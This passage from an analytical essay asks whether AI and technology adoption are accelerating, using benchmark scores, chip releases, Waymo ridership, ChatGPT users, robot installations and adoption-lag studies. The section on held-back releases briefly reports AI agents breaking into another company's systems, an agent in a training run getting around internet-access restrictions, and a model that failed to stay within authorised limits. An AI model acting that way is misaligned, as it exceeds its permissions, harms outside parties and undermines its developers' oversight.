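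The best ECI score rose by about 36 points over the 17 changes of leader, or only about two points per change. A model's score can easily be off by that much, so some of the leaders may not have been better than the models they replaced. The trend line for reasoning models has been straight since September 2024, so I read the quick turnover as evidence of competition rather than acceleration.

 

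Competitors are close behind one another. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong suggests that AI models may be turning into a commodity if the top model's edge over the pack has really shrunk from 26% to 6%. The direction is plausible, but percentages of a score on Epoch's ECI scale mean little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A model scoring 150 is 7% ahead of one scoring 140, but it would be 25% ahead if Epoch had set every score 100 points lower.

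#### An older debate about computers

In the 1990s, many people believed that personal computer models were staying on the market for less and less time. Barry Bayus, a marketing professor, tested this with records of how long desktop models were sold between 1974 and 1992. He found that firms were not systematically shortening the lives of products within their own lines, according to INFORMS's *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998). Several generations of technology were on sale at once, and some customers chose the older ones, perhaps because they cost less. One lesson for managers was that a firm worried about its rivals could keep product development at a constant level instead of spending more to speed it up.

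Comparing each firm with itself matters because the average time products stay on sale across an industry can fall even when no firm has changed. If ten firms each keep a model on sale for three years, and ten new firms enter and keep theirs for one, the average drops from three years to two. The same could happen in AI as more companies release models. A test like Bayus's would follow each developer separately and record when it withdrew a model, not just when a better one appeared.

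#### Chips and humanoid robots

Nvidia announced its main AI chips at nearly constant intervals until recently: the A100 in May 2020, the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 in March 2024. By the company's own specifications, the H100 was about 3.2 times as fast as the A100 at 16-bit calculations, and the B200 was about 2.3 times as fast as the H100. 16-bit speed therefore grew more slowly over the second interval.

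Nvidia then promised a new chip every year, but full generations came less often. The first yearly chip, Blackwell Ultra, had about 50% more memory than the B200 and was faster at low-precision calculations, but hardly any faster at 16-bit ones. The next full generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, according to HotHardware. That was more than a year and a half after Blackwell chips first reached customers in quantity.

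For humanoid robots, even the gain per release is hard to measure. The American company Figure showed its first robot walking in October 2023, launched its second in August 2024 and its third in October 2025. The gap between robots grew from 10 months to 14, but no common test covers all three, so nobody can tell whether progress slowed or the third robot was a bigger step.

### Releases that companies held back

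Companies sometimes lengthen a cycle on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training meant for deployment, according to Axios, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools.

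The clearest effect on a release date came later that month. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October would have shortened the gap to between 28 and 58 days.

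OpenAI may have kept most of the technical progress behind GPT-6.1 and used it in GPT-6.2. The training pauses did delay the work itself, but they were short. At 14 ECI points a year, a complete two-week halt would delay about half a point of progress, far too little to show up in the index. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. These decisions show that a developer's speed depends partly on how much risk it accepts, which no equation for a feedback loop includes.

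### From demonstration to paid service

Waymo has the best-documented path from demonstration to service. The project began in 2009 as part of Google, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. In 2015 one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. The public could first hail a driverless car in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after the project began.

Growth since then has been much faster. The 2024 figures come from *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) and *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024), and the later ones from *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs).

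| Date | Paid rides per week | Doubling time since the previous row | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months | 17,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months | 23,000 |

Waymo is adding rides slightly faster than before, but its doubling time has almost quadrupled. Its percentage growth rate, which is what matters for a claim of compounding, has therefore fallen. The doubling times are approximate because they are based on the dates of round-number announcements, but the error is too small to reverse the trend.

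Yearly totals make growth look faster. Waymo (2025) reported more than 14 million trips in 2025, over three times as many as in 2024. That ratio compares the averages for the two years, so it still includes much of the rapid growth of late 2024. Waymo also said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It would have to double from 500,000 in March 2026 in about nine months, slightly faster than the previous doubling.

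When Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion, one of its investors credited the company with a "compounding data advantage". The ride counts can't confirm this, because they also depend on how many cars Waymo buys, where regulators let it operate and how many people want a ride, though better driving may have allowed it to enter new places. For the same reasons, a longer doubling time for rides doesn't mean that Waymo's software is improving more slowly.

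#### How long each city takes

Waymo operated in 10 markets by March 2026. Four of them, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, had opened in a single month. Assuming those four provided very few rides at first, the other six averaged more than 80,000 rides a week each. The company planned to expand testing and start new services in 20 more cities that year.

A company that opens in four cities in a month may be preparing more cities at once, not preparing each one faster. If every city takes 18 months to prepare, a company that prepares one at a time opens in two cities in three years, while a company that prepares ten at once opens in all ten after 18 months. Finding out whether preparation is getting faster requires the start and end dates for each city.

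The evidence on how quickly robotaxis spread to new cities is mixed. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can in some cases go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months. Expansion is much slower elsewhere, especially where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. In Nashville, Waymo's cars began driving with no one at the wheel in February 2026, but the company didn't plan to sell rides until later in the year. A few months is still a big improvement on the eleven years before the first service opened, which is expected once a company has a working system to copy. It also means that permits and local preparation can now take longer than the technical work, and a better driving model does little to speed them up.

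#### Humanoids announced, shipped and at work

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage, and figures for them often mix up machines that companies have announced, machines they have shipped and machines that do useful work. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, estimates that about 7,000 were sold worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

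Many of those 7,000 humanoids were not doing a job. Buyers used some of them only to collect data for training AI models, so these robots contribute to the feedback loop in robotics but are not yet a result of it. Carmakers that are testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten. Nobody seems to have counted the humanoids that do productive work without constant help, but the number must therefore be well below 7,000.

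Bank of America expects companies to ship about 90,000 humanoids in 2026, 13 times the IFR's count for 2025. It forecasts 1.2 million for 2030, which implies that shipments will less than double each year, on average, after 2026. Such a sudden jump followed by much slower growth would be odd. The bank probably either counts robots the IFR leaves out, such as those for research and entertainment, or has set its 2026 forecast too high.

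Even the best-known robots can take years to go from demonstration to service. Boston Dynamics first presented its Atlas robot in 2013 and still hasn't deployed it on a large scale, although today's electric version is a new design from 2024. Tesla announced its Optimus robot in 2021. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says it will be among the hardest products to mass-produce because almost all its parts are new and have no existing supply chain. Progress in AI can speed up teaching a robot a task, but companies still have to set up factories for its motors and hands.

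### From first sale to widespread use

Software can spread much faster because most customers already own the equipment they need. OpenAI said that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week in November 2023, a year after its launch. It reported 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The doublings took about ten months, six months and seven and a half months, so growth was very fast, but the doubling time didn't keep shrinking.

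User growth can't continue at this rate for long. Eight hundred million is about a tenth of the world's population, and if the number kept doubling every seven and a half months, everyone on Earth would be using ChatGPT by the end of 2027. Growth will therefore slow even if the models improve faster than ever. The count is also a poor measure of how much work people hand over, because a weekly user may be someone who asks one question.

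Surveys of firms show slower growth, but the US Census Bureau changed its regular question about AI use in late 2025, so earlier and later figures are not directly comparable. The bureau previously asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% two years later. It then began asking about AI used in any business function, which includes tasks such as marketing and bookkeeping. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes to the new question had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months.

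Most of the jump between the two series at the end of 2025 came from the change in wording, so joining them would misleadingly show adoption almost doubling within a few months. Whether adoption grew faster in the new series than in the old one depends on the scale. The share rose by about a quarter of a percentage point a month on the old question and half a point a month on the new one. But the doubling time lengthened from about 17 months to about 28, and growth on the log-odds scale was roughly 30% slower. The two questions cover different uses, so none of these comparisons is strong, and together they provide no clear evidence of acceleration.

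#### Five million factory robots

Ordinary industrial robots have spread far more widely than humanoids. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11%. The number in operation rose 9% to a record 5 million.

At that rate the stock doubles about every eight years. It had more than doubled in the previous seven, so its growth has slowed a little. Growth in new installations has sped up. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) gives 542,000 for 2024, just over twice as many as ten years before, or roughly 7% growth a year. Growth of 11% is faster, but it isn't a trend, because it is a single good year after installations had stayed between 500,000 and 600,000 for four years.

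China accounted for almost all of the increase. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the country installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 20%. Subtracting China's figures from the world totals leaves about 247,000 installations elsewhere in 2024 and 249,000 in 2025, a rise of less than 1%. Installations in the European Union fell by 11%. China's national robotics strategy and the growth of its car industry, which installed 38% more robots than the year before, explain this pattern better than advances in AI do. If better AI were making robots attractive to factories everywhere, demand should have risen more widely.

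The IFR doesn't expect acceleration either. According to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026), it forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026, up 9%, and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year after 2026. The forecast could be too low if AI lets robots do new kinds of work. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, are already growing faster. They rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000.

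### Two centuries of adoption

Economists have found that new technologies reach countries sooner than they used to, and that this began long before AI. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They covered 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003.

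Records often begin long after a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of its growth. In simplified form, and leaving out the effect of national income, their curve is

$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - T)$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of how much a country uses the technology in year $t$, and $T$ is the year the technology arrived. The last term makes growth rapid at first and then slower. $\ln(t-T)$ rises by 0.41 between the second and third years after arrival, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. The technology must therefore have arrived recently if use is growing rapidly but slowing quickly, and long ago if the curve is nearly straight. For steam and motor ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

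The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010. For technologies invented ten years later, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Showing that AI has made technology spread faster therefore requires evidence that lags are shrinking faster than this two-century-old trend would predict.

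#### Why recent lags look so short

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks and green energy. The average lag is 41 years. The table gives examples, with the 99th percentile as a guide to the longest lags.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
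| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 131 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 111 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 103 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 68 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 19 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years | 40 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 10 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 4 years |

Part of the decline is probably an artefact, because a recent technology hasn't had time to show a long lag. Comin and Hobijn included only countries with more than ten yearly observations, and their data ended in 2003. A country therefore needed internet records from 1993 or earlier, so its lag could not be longer than ten years. The average excludes countries that went online later.

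The newer study may have the same problem. Its 4G data run from 2012 to 2023. If it kept the rule of more than ten observations, a country needed 4G by 2013 to be included. That is four years after the invention date, which matches the 99th percentile in the table. For 3G, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 12 years, which also matches.

At least part of the decline must be real, though. An improved steelmaking process from 1950 took 14 years on average to reach a country, and about 27 at most, although the data would have allowed much longer lags. Railways and telephones took far longer. So adoption lags have fallen, but the figures of a few years for the newest technologies exaggerate the drop.

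Fink and colleagues also find that lags have shrunk much faster for technologies invented after 1990, by 5.7% for each later year of invention instead of 0.9%. But this finding depends on only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G. Each could build on the masts and customers of the one before, and the researchers count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Solar power and electric vehicles took decades, though their lags also depend on a debatable starting point. The researchers date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although companies were selling them around 1900.

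ChatGPT resembles 4G in this respect. It arrived almost everywhere at once because people already had phones and internet connections, so its adoption lag would be close to zero in most countries. However, Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that although rich and poor countries came to adopt technologies at more similar times over two centuries, they diverged in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, although they are ahead in 4G coverage.

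Factory robots show how long that later stage can last. General Motors installed the first one in 1961, and every large economy now has them. Yet IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) give a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 469 in Germany and 1,066 in South Korea. If the average rose by 9% a year, as fast as the stock of robots grew in 2025, it would take another 23 years to reach South Korea's present level.
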